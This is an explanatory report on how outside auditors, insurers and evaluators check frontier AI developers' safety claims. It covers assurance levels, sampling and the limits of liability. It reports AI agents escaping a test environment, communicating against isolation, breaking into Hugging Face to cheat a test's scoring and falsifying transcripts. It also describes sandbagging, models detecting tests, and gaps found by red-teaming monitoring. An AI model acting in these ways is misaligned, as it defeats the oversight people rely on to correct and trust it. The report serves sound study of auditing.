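# Private Insurers and Third-Party Auditors in AI Oversight

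## Why would anyone outside an AI company need to check its safety claims?

Third-party oversight of artificial intelligence means that outside organisations check AI developers' safety claims. Governments run some of these organisations. Many others are private: research groups that test models, audit firms, certification bodies, and insurers that decide whether to cover losses an AI system might cause. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable general-purpose models.

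Private checking of new technology is much older than AI. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged homeowners to build in brick, and that property insurers later paid to develop standards and certificates for electrical equipment. (Trout works for an AI insurance start-up and argues for a large role for insurers.) The practice is new in frontier AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, judged that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. The first US law to require a yearly audit of large frontier developers passed in Illinois in July 2026, and its audit requirement takes effect in 2028.

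### One claim, seen from outside

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. Part of the evidence came from OpenAI's own set of cyber "jailbreak" tests, which try to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

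A customer deciding whether to use Astra can read both percentages and see an improvement. But the announcement did not include the test prompts, so the customer cannot tell how hard the simulated attackers tried, or whether the 8.5 per cent of requests that got through were trivial or the worst in the set. The customer could run its own attacks on the released model, but would not know how they compare with OpenAI's. Developers usually give more detail in a system card, the technical report published with a model, but outsiders cannot fully check those either. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian laboratory Simula, compares that card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reports that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, some of which depended on internal test software, large computing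 budgets or model configurations that the public cannot use. The analysis found similar practices across the industry.

A regulator sees somewhat more under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith. But the developer writes the summaries, and an official who suspects that a statement is misleading needs the evidence behind it.

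Getting that evidence can be hard even with subpoenas. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that OpenAI then answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI disputes this account, pointing to a detailed technical report, a separate independent report that it commissioned and published, and its continuing contact with the attorney general's office.

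The injured third party in that case was Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and got into the platform's production database. OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were responsible, after days of speculation, according to ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident*. Five weeks later, OpenAI disclosed in a technical report that it had received an earlier warning. A monitoring tool had alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, and on-call staff had decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A victim in this position has no contract with the developer and so no contractual right to see its records. It also cannot get the incident reports that companies file with California, because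 they are closed to public records requests, as CalMatters (2025) explained before SB 53 took effect.

A released model's refusal rate would not have helped Hugging Face judge the danger from inside OpenAI's laboratory, because OpenAI had reduced the models' cyber refusals for the test. OpenAI also says retrospective tests indicate that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the incident. That may be true, but to check it, Hugging Face would need the logs, the models and the safeguards as they were at the time, all of which OpenAI holds.

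### Information asymmetry and three kinds of checking

Economists call this situation information asymmetry, meaning that one side knows facts that matter to the other, and the other cannot discover them at a reasonable cost. Publishing more information helps up to a point, but Brundage and colleagues argue that it cannot eliminate the asymmetry, because many of the relevant details are confidential for good reason and take an expert to interpret. For instance, a public list of the prompts that got past Astra's refusals would mainly help attackers.

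Even a careful reader could not assess some safety claims, because they report a company's judgement. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. Readers would need to see the company's reasoning to know how close the evidence came to "moderate".

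Standards writers classify checks by who performs them. In first-party checking, a developer examines itself, as OpenAI does through its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders. Second-party checking is done by someone with a direct stake in a deal, such as a bank that tests a model before buying it. In third-party checking, the examiner belongs to neither side. The third-party label is the easiest to apply too loosely, since a developer can choose an outside body, pay it and decide what it may see. Brundage and colleagues therefore define frontier AI auditing as using deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards.

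### What the checkers sell and what they risk

An evaluator runs tests on a model and reports the results. For example, it might measure how often Astra helps a simulated attacker, but not examine how OpenAI's management responds to the findings. It pays for expert labour and computing time with developers' fees, government budgets or charitable grants. Its reputation suffers if it is wrong, but it may also lose work for being right, because developers usually grant non-public access through private contracts and may not offer another after unwelcome results. Developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

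An auditor uses records, interviews and tests to compare what a company does with a stated requirement, and sells a signed opinion. The audited company commonly pays. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allows this but forbids the developer from making any payment depend on the result, and bars either party from having a financial interest in the other. A careless auditor can lose clients and, in some circumstances, be successfully sued by people who relied on the opinion. How far this liability extends in AI is unsettled, and Brundage and colleagues list clear liability rules among the things the field still needs.

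A certification body decides whether a product, system or organisation meets a named standard. If it does, the body issues a certificate that customers can rely on without repeating the assessment. Applicants pay for the assessment and usually for follow-up visits. The body's main asset is the credibility of its mark. If an accreditation authority has formally recognised the body as competent, the authority can also withdraw that recognition, and the body could then lose much of its business.

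An insurer charges customers a fee to cover certain losses. It inspects customers for its own benefit, so it is more like a buyer than a neutral examiner. It may require safety standards as a condition of cover, charge careful customers less, or monitor them during the contract. If it underestimates the danger, it pays claims out of its own capital. Its losses grow more directly with the harm than those of any other checker, but only for harm the policy covers and only up to the policy's limit.

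### How insurance works, and where liability runs out

A customer pays a premium, and in return the insurer covers losses up to the policy limit. An exclusion removes a class of loss from the cover, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related losses. Underwriting means judging an applicant's risk and setting the terms of the policy. Insurers also buy reinsurance, under which another company takes a share of their losses. They need it most where one event, such as a flaw in a widely used model, could produce claims from many customers.

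Information asymmetry causes two problems for insurers. The first is adverse selection, which arises before the contract. Suppose half the applicants will cost an insurer $1 million a year on average and half will cost $3 million, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. It charges everyone $2 million. The safer firms leave because they are overcharged, the average cost of those who remain rises to $3 million, and the insurer has to raise its price. The second problem is moral hazard, which arises after the contract. A developer that knows someone else will pay may run a dangerous test that it would otherwise have postponed. An insurer that can observe safety practices can guard against both problems, which is why insurers and auditors need each other's skills.

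Trout argues that insurance can lead companies to take more care when their incentive to do so was already too weak, although moral hazard might suggest that it can only make them more careless. One reason to expect a weak incentive among AI developers is that they may be judgment-proof, meaning that they could not pay the damages a court could award. The threat of being sued deters a judgment-proof company only up to the value of what it owns.

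Suppose an AI developer has $10 billion in assets and a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only its $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year. A safeguard that costs $200 million a year and halves the chance of disaster would reduce society's expected loss by $500 million a year, but the company's by only $50 million. If the company considered only its own finances, it would decline the safeguard.

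If the company also has an insurance policy that pays up to $40 billion on top of its own assets, the safeguard cuts the insurer's expected payout by $200 million a year. If the insurer passes that on as a lower premium, the company gains $250 million in all and buys the safeguard. This depends on whether the insurer can see that the safeguard exists and works, and whether anyone will sell such a policy. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough cover for lawsuits over much smaller harms.

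### What the developers promise, and what counts as a catastrophe

Outsiders can most easily hold a developer to its frontier AI framework, a published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow one. They must describe, among other things, their capability thresholds, their safeguards, their use of third-party assessors, and how they protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of such companies at roughly five to eight.

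The developer still chooses the thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimise the associated risks before releasing a model that reaches a "High" capability level, and a model at the "Critical" level needs such safeguards during development as well. OpenAI's September statement about Astra, which used almost the same words, reported that the company had met a standard it wrote itself, as judged by its own staff. An outside compliance audit could check whether OpenAI followed its framework, and an adequacy assessment could check whether the framework is good enough. A developer with lax thresholds could do well in the audit but badly in the assessment.

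Catastrophic risk has a precise meaning in these laws. California wrote the definition, New York adopted it when it amended its own act, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, and Illinois followed, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

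- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The laws exclude risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to.

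Many harms fall below this threshold. A model that caused ten thousand separate small frauds would do great damage without any single incident being large enough to qualify. The same high threshold also limits what developers must report to California. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face that injured nobody and cost less than $1 billion would be a reportable "critical safety incident" only if the model had used deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also examine ordinary malfunctions, data theft and social harms such as addiction to AI.

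Many developers train their models on chips rented from compute providers. These providers' usage data could also help show whether a model crosses the threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations at which the state laws begin to apply.

| Actor | Information it has | Power it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training records, test results, incident logs, internal debate | Decides what to build, release and disclose, and usually whom to let in |
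| Auditor | Non-public records and interviews, as far as law or contract opens them | Can publish or withhold a favourable opinion; cannot order changes |
| Certification body | The applicant's evidence, measured against a standard | Can grant, refuse or withdraw a certificate |
| Insurer | Application answers, its own inspections, claims from many customers | Sets price and conditions; can exclude a risk or refuse cover |
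| Compute provider | Who rents chips, how many and for how long; less about the purpose | Can refuse or cut off service |
| Government | Required filings, incident reports, the results of subpoenas | Can legislate, license, fine and sue |

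## How does an auditor check a developer's safety claims?

Suppose a developer releases a model and says, "We ran dangerous-capability tests before release, and the results were below our threshold." A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. Before collecting evidence, an auditor has to work out what the developer is claiming. Here the claims are that its staff ran the tests, that they finished before the release, that they tested the same model customers now use, and that the scores fell below a limit set in advance. The auditor can verify most of this from records. But readers will also assume that the tests would have revealed a dangerous capability if the model had one, which is a scientific question that records alone can't answer.

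### Finding a standard to audit against

The auditor next needs a standard to compare the developer's conduct with. In a compliance audit this is usually the developer's own frontier AI framework, but these frameworks are often too vague to test. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) gives two examples. OpenAI's first framework described its risk thresholds as "speculative", and under Anthropic's 2025 policy the company "may" ask outside experts for input. It is hard to imagine evidence that Anthropic had broken that commitment. The paper recommends that developers name the conditions under which they must consult someone.

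Auditors in other industries turn vague commitments into controls, which are specific steps that somebody either took or did not take. For example, a developer might promise that its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe) will stay accurate after release. For this promise, Homewood and colleagues suggest controls such as naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. For the claim about dangerous-capability tests, a control might require the test team to file its results and a second person to compare them with the threshold before anyone can approve a release. Writing controls costs more than grading a framework line by line, and rigid controls can fail to cover new risks, but they leave much less to interpretation.

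None of this shows that the threshold is in the right place. Suppose a developer promises to hold back a model only if it can guide a complete novice through every step of making a biological weapon. A model that gave a trained biologist the two steps they were missing could score far below that threshold. If the developer ran its tests properly and followed its release procedure, a compliance auditor would be correct to pass it.

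*Show Your Work* (2026), by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the Illinois law requires auditors only to check a company against its own framework. Industry groups had objected that audits were premature because no accepted safety standards existed. The centre replies that auditors can do this check without first settling what counts as safe, although it wants other states to set substantive standards too.

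An adequacy assessment needs a standard from outside the company. The assessor asks which harms are plausible, how an attacker would cause them, whether a model would cross the company's threshold before it became dangerous, and whether the safeguards would withstand a determined attack. Brundage and colleagues want frontier AI auditors to assess both adequacy and compliance, comparing a developer with regulation and industry best practice as well as with its own policies. They acknowledge, however, that existing regulation contains few substantive standards and that nobody has yet written detailed, widely accepted audit criteria for frontier AI. Two competent assessors could therefore reach different verdicts on the same developer. A compliance audit largely avoids this problem because it does not examine whether the threshold is adequate.

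### Agreeing scope and access

An audit can also go wrong by looking at too little. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a finding that is correct about the part examined and misleading about the company. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor checks the flagship product and misses an internal model with weaker safeguards.
- The developer changes the system after the test, perhaps by adding a tool or loosening a filter.
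- Each component is safe alone, but the combination is not.
- The public interface is secure, while the servers that hold the model weights are exposed.

They would therefore have auditors examine the whole company: its models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and its governance, including who approves releases and whether staff cut corners.

The developer and the auditor then have to agree on how much access the auditor gets to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers that pass through its layers as it works. Grey-box access is somewhere between the two.

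In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much deeper access to a model helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how far into a model each network could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. In one task, the networks estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups of people, and more queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access. In another, access to the model's internals was decisive for detecting when a developer had reported the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor sent. In a third, the networks had to detect lies told by four large language models. Seeing one hidden layer gave most of the benefit of deeper access, and seeing more did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

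The first two tasks used small classifiers that the researchers built themselves, so the results may not carry over to a frontier developer. Still, they suggest as a rule of thumb that an auditor who trusts the developer's answers and wants a more precise measurement may only need more queries, while one who suspects the answers are false needs to see inside the model. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which researchers hid an objective in a model and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, and a team with only black-box access failed.

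Developers have reasons to resist giving auditors access. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, they report, an insider from Amazon Web Services noticed a flaw during a security compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. The usual precautions are to have auditors work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices, to log every file they open, and to divide the most sensitive material among several people.

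Brundage and colleagues add that a secure test environment should protect the auditor too, since a developer that can watch the tests can prepare its next model for them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out a system that hides each side's confidential material from the other, using software called PySyft and protected areas of Nvidia chips. So far it has worked only on small models that are not in commercial use.

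If a developer still refuses to provide evidence and has no adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assume that the evidence is unfavourable (an "adverse inference"). *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a blunter rule. The lowest of the paper's four ratings means that the auditor did not get enough access, and a single such rating at any stage of a system's life sets the overall result, so a developer that obstructed the audit could not get a clean result.

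### How much assurance to buy

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how thoroughly the auditor investigated and how much the auditor took on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What a reader can conclude | What could remain hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box tests of several model versions, with safety filters on and off; some documents and interviews | The auditor found no glaring problem in the system examined | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
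| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, records of release decisions, interviews across several teams | In the areas sampled, the developer did what it said it did | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything, continuous monitoring | The developer has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties |
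| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams | The developer is complying, even if it has the means and the motive to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

The January 2026 paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 several million dollars a year, but it calls these figures very uncertain. These are small sums for a leading developer, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. When the paper appeared, auditors had piloted only AAL-1. It estimated that AAL-3 audits could be possible in early 2027 at the earliest and AAL-4 audits in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon.

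At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it, and Brundage and colleagues concede that such work would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

Independence requirements also become stricter at higher levels. Lead auditors should own no shares in the developer, and audit firms should disclose financial ties and avoid depending on one client for much of their income. From AAL-2, people who move between developers and audit firms should observe a cooling-off period. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer should pay for the audit.

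### Gathering evidence and testing controls

Homewood and colleagues sort an auditor's evidence into four kinds. For the claim about dangerous-capability tests, structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, would show who was supposed to approve the release. Procedural evidence, such as internal reports and approval emails, would show whether that person did so. Operational evidence comes from interviews and watching staff work, and might reveal that the approver signed without reading the results. Technical evidence includes the test logs and the model itself, which the auditor can use to check that the results are real.

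Documents are the easiest evidence to hand over, but they may be the least useful without someone to explain them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are no more useful to an auditor than none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. Yet employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, their pay depends on the launch, or an admission could later help prove negligence in court. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, anonymous reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

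An auditor rarely has time to test every control, and small samples can miss problems. Suppose a developer made 200 changes to its released systems last year, and 10 of them went out without the required safety sign-off. An auditor who picks 20 changes at random has about a one in three chance of seeing none of the violations. With 60 changes, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. But a random sample can't include changes missing from the list it is drawn from, and a developer could leave off a change it wanted to hide.

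An auditor also has to look for evidence against the developer's claim. This could include an abandoned test run with a higher score, an employee's written objection, or a threshold that changed after the results came in. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to rerun a sample of the developer's own tests and to choose some of the methods themselves. They also suggest that auditors record their questions and pass marks before seeing any results, so that neither side can adjust the criteria to fit.

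### Why a test result can mislead

An auditor can confirm a developer's score by rerunning the test, but the test may still be a poor measure of the danger. The testers may have used weak prompts or given the model too few tools, in which case a low score shows only that they failed to draw out what the model can do.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, also become less useful as models improve. Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, their scores no longer show which is better, and the difference between 97 and 98 per cent may come from mistakes in the answer key. If a model has nearly mastered a test for a dangerous capability, the developer cannot use that test to show that the model is below a threshold. It needs a harder test, or it has to assume that the model has the capability. Scores can also rise because the questions have leaked into the training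 data. Auditors can write private questions and plant "canary" text among them, which can later reveal whether a developer trained on them.

A harder problem is that models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. Among each closed-source company's models, the newest did best, and developers have released stronger models since.

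Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, reports no systematic effect on outcomes, although three open-weight models acted unsafely less often when their written reasoning mentioned that the situation might be a test. For one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the rate was 24 per cent in those cases and 39 per cent otherwise. In one episode, the model's reasoning included a guess that the testers wanted it to carry out a dangerous pour, and it went ahead.

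Reading a model's reasoning may not help auditors for much longer. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, but newer ones no longer visibly did.

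The main worry in a dangerous-capability test is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Auditors disagree about what to do. Chiodo wants to sample a model's behaviour when nothing suggests that anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use do not let auditors anticipate new problems. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to test awareness changed a model's safety-relevant behaviour. An auditor with white-box access could run the same test with and without those signals and compare the results, but this is the kind of access that developers are most reluctant to give.

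Until methods improve, auditors can at least make more limited claims. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that when a model is known to behave differently in tests and in real use, any safety claim should be narrowed to reflect the difference. It gives the example of training by OpenAI that reduced covert misbehaviour in tests but also made models better at recognising their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from the models recognising the test.

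### One claim at two levels of assurance

At AAL-1, an auditor who accepted the claim about dangerous-capability tests might have the following evidence:

- a signed statement from the developer that it ran the tests, with dates;
- a summary of the results and a copy of the threshold;
- interviews with a few key staff about who approves releases;
- the auditor's own black-box tests, run with the safety filters off, which found no sign of the capability.

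The claim could be false even if all of this is genuine. The staff might have tested an earlier version of the model, or tested five versions and reported the lowest score. The person who signed the statement might not know that this happened.

At AAL-3, the auditor would have much more:

- tamper-evident logs of every test run, including abandoned ones;
- a technical match between the model that the staff tested and the one that customers use;
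- a dated history of the threshold, showing that nobody raised it after seeing the results;
- reruns of the developer's tests, and harder ones in which specialists retrained the model to bring out hidden abilities;
- a search of the model's internals for signs of sandbagging;
- computing records that account for all major training runs;
- private interviews with the people who ran the tests and with anyone who disagreed with the decision.

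An auditor with this evidence could probably detect a swapped model or a selective report, but not a capability that nobody yet knows how to draw out, or one that appears only when a customer connects the model to new tools. A developer that had corrupted the logging system might also go undetected. The audit would not establish whether the threshold was low enough unless the auditor had been asked to assess that.

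### The opinion, and how long it lasts

Before finalising the report, the auditor shows the developer a draft so that it can correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues want the developer's replies kept on file so that later readers can see what it objected to. The finished report should state what the auditor examined, what it left out, the assurance level, and the conclusions and the reasons for them.

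Auditors increasingly have AI tools to help with this work. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) would let AI systems collect evidence but leave the audit opinion to a named person with the authority to withhold it. It grades an audit on who controls the auditor, whether the auditing system is too closely related to the system it checks, and how well outsiders can verify the records. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so when an AI model audits the work of its own model family, the audit gets zero however good its records are.

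The full report normally goes to the developer's board, and sometimes to a regulator, while the public gets a summary. The contents of that summary are disputed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, citing trade secrets. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with the right to publish. Under his proposal, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that such redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Her concern is reasonable, because "proprietary" could cover almost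 anything in a developer's files.

Even a complete report goes out of date, because developers keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues propose continuous auditing, in which auditors review each part of a company as often as it changes. An auditor might review governance once or twice a year, examine each major training run, release or serious incident as it happens, and use automated monitoring for the settings of live systems. The auditor's opinion would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety filters, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if one of them changed materially. There is no agreed definition of a material change. If small updates counted, a developer that updates its product every week would never hold a valid opinion, but if only very large changes counted, the opinion would cover a system that no longer existed.

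Evaluators who work inside the company could notice changes sooner. American regulators already use resident inspectors for nuclear plants and large banks. But Chiodo warns that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will find it harder to criticise people who have become friends. Soon after Amodei's proposal, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026).

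### What internal audit can add

A developer can also have its own internal auditors, who check the company's governance, risk management and controls. They report directly to the board, so the managers whose work they examine do not control what the board hears. Internal audit is standard in listed companies and banks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) considers what internal auditors could examine at a frontier developer. Audits of models give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they cost the most, delay releases the most and go out of date fastest. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and incident response, stay valid for longer. Audits of governance last longest and cost least, but they provide little evidence of what a model can do.

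Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a team that combines a chief audit executive inside the company with specialists from outside. The permanent staff could handle the most sensitive material, and the outsiders would bring skills and some independence.

An internal audit team could make an outside audit cheaper and better. The team works at the developer all year, so it can inspect a release decision while memories are fresh and check that managers have fixed earlier problems. It can also examine models that only employees use, which outside assessments have mostly not covered. Homewood and colleagues suggest that developers complete an internal review before the outside auditor arrives. The outside auditor could then start from the internal team's files and retest a sample of the results.

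Internal audit may be enough for some legal purposes. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which many frontier developers have signed, requires signatories to assign responsibility for assurance about how they handle systemic risk, but lets them choose whether insiders or outsiders provide it. Brundage and colleagues do not think internal audit is independent enough to provide credible assurance by itself. The board would learn more about its own company, but customers and regulators would still rely on the company's account of itself.

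## What have outside reviews of AI developers found so far?

Much of the public record of outside reviews in 2026 comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access to their models and provided free tokens, the units of text by which developers measure and charge for use. Its standard policy is not to accept payment from companies for assessing them.

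METR's broadest exercise this year was a pilot study of the risk that AI agents working inside a company could start operating outside its control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the period from 16 February to 16 March. METR stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions.

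### Checking Anthropic's reasoning

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which set out its evidence that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them with the company's cooperation. In March, METR reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning the risk that the model would deliberately work against the people using it. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy. METR (2026) covers both the version of 11 February and a later one that METR received on 3 March, before the public report had been updated to match. METR expected Anthropic to make that update.

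In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. METR found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR had also found in earlier research that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It added that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

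An expert could find some of these faults by reading the argument closely, but other parts of the report were harder to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, including its internal tests of AI research ability. METR saw some of this evidence through other joint work but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

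### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI invited METR to study what the models had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

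The team planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. In its first report to the company, the team raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited it back for two more days to clear them up. In its second report, the team pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited it a third time and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. The three researchers spent six days on site in total, with access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have published from a weaker set of records. Only OpenAI could decide whether to let them continue.

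The team found that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that the team evaluated. All the falsification the team saw was small in scale, but it is a problem for auditors, who often treat such transcripts as a reliable record of what a model did.

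OpenAI paid no fee but let METR use its models for free, and METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. That is within the range that Brundage and colleagues gave for the cost of an entire audit at their lowest assurance level. The transcripts were far too long for the three researchers to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Stan (2026) points out in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the inquiry used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This is a weakness, although the researchers directed the work.

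The inquiry was also limited in scope. OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, says the inquiry did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, or how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were. OpenAI had separately disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The inquiry also excluded the decision by OpenAI's staff, after the alert of 27 June, that the evaluation did not need to stop.

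This is apparently the independent report that OpenAI cites in its dispute with California. But it is about the agents' conduct and gives almost no help in judging the company's. METR did not see or confirm OpenAI's own account of the incident before OpenAI published it.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the high-level scope and terms of the engagement. It limited the team to thirty verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning. The private version had more than a hundred, so the team paraphrased some of the rest. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. The team also changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

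METR acknowledges in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that the team knew a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These considerations affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, and nothing in the report suggests that it changed a finding to please OpenAI. But readers cannot tell which sentences would have been blunter without these concerns.

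According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough investigation of such an incident would require running every model involved and trying to reproduce the behaviour, seeing complete transcripts or test environments, interviewing staff, and searching the training data for signs of similar incidents. To go deeper, investigators would remove parts of the training data and study how the model's behaviour changed. The August team had some of this, including conversations with staff and a large set of transcripts, but its remit did not cover training, where the behaviour may have begun.

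In October 2026, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* described wider monitoring the same month.

### How much faster is Anthropic improving its models?

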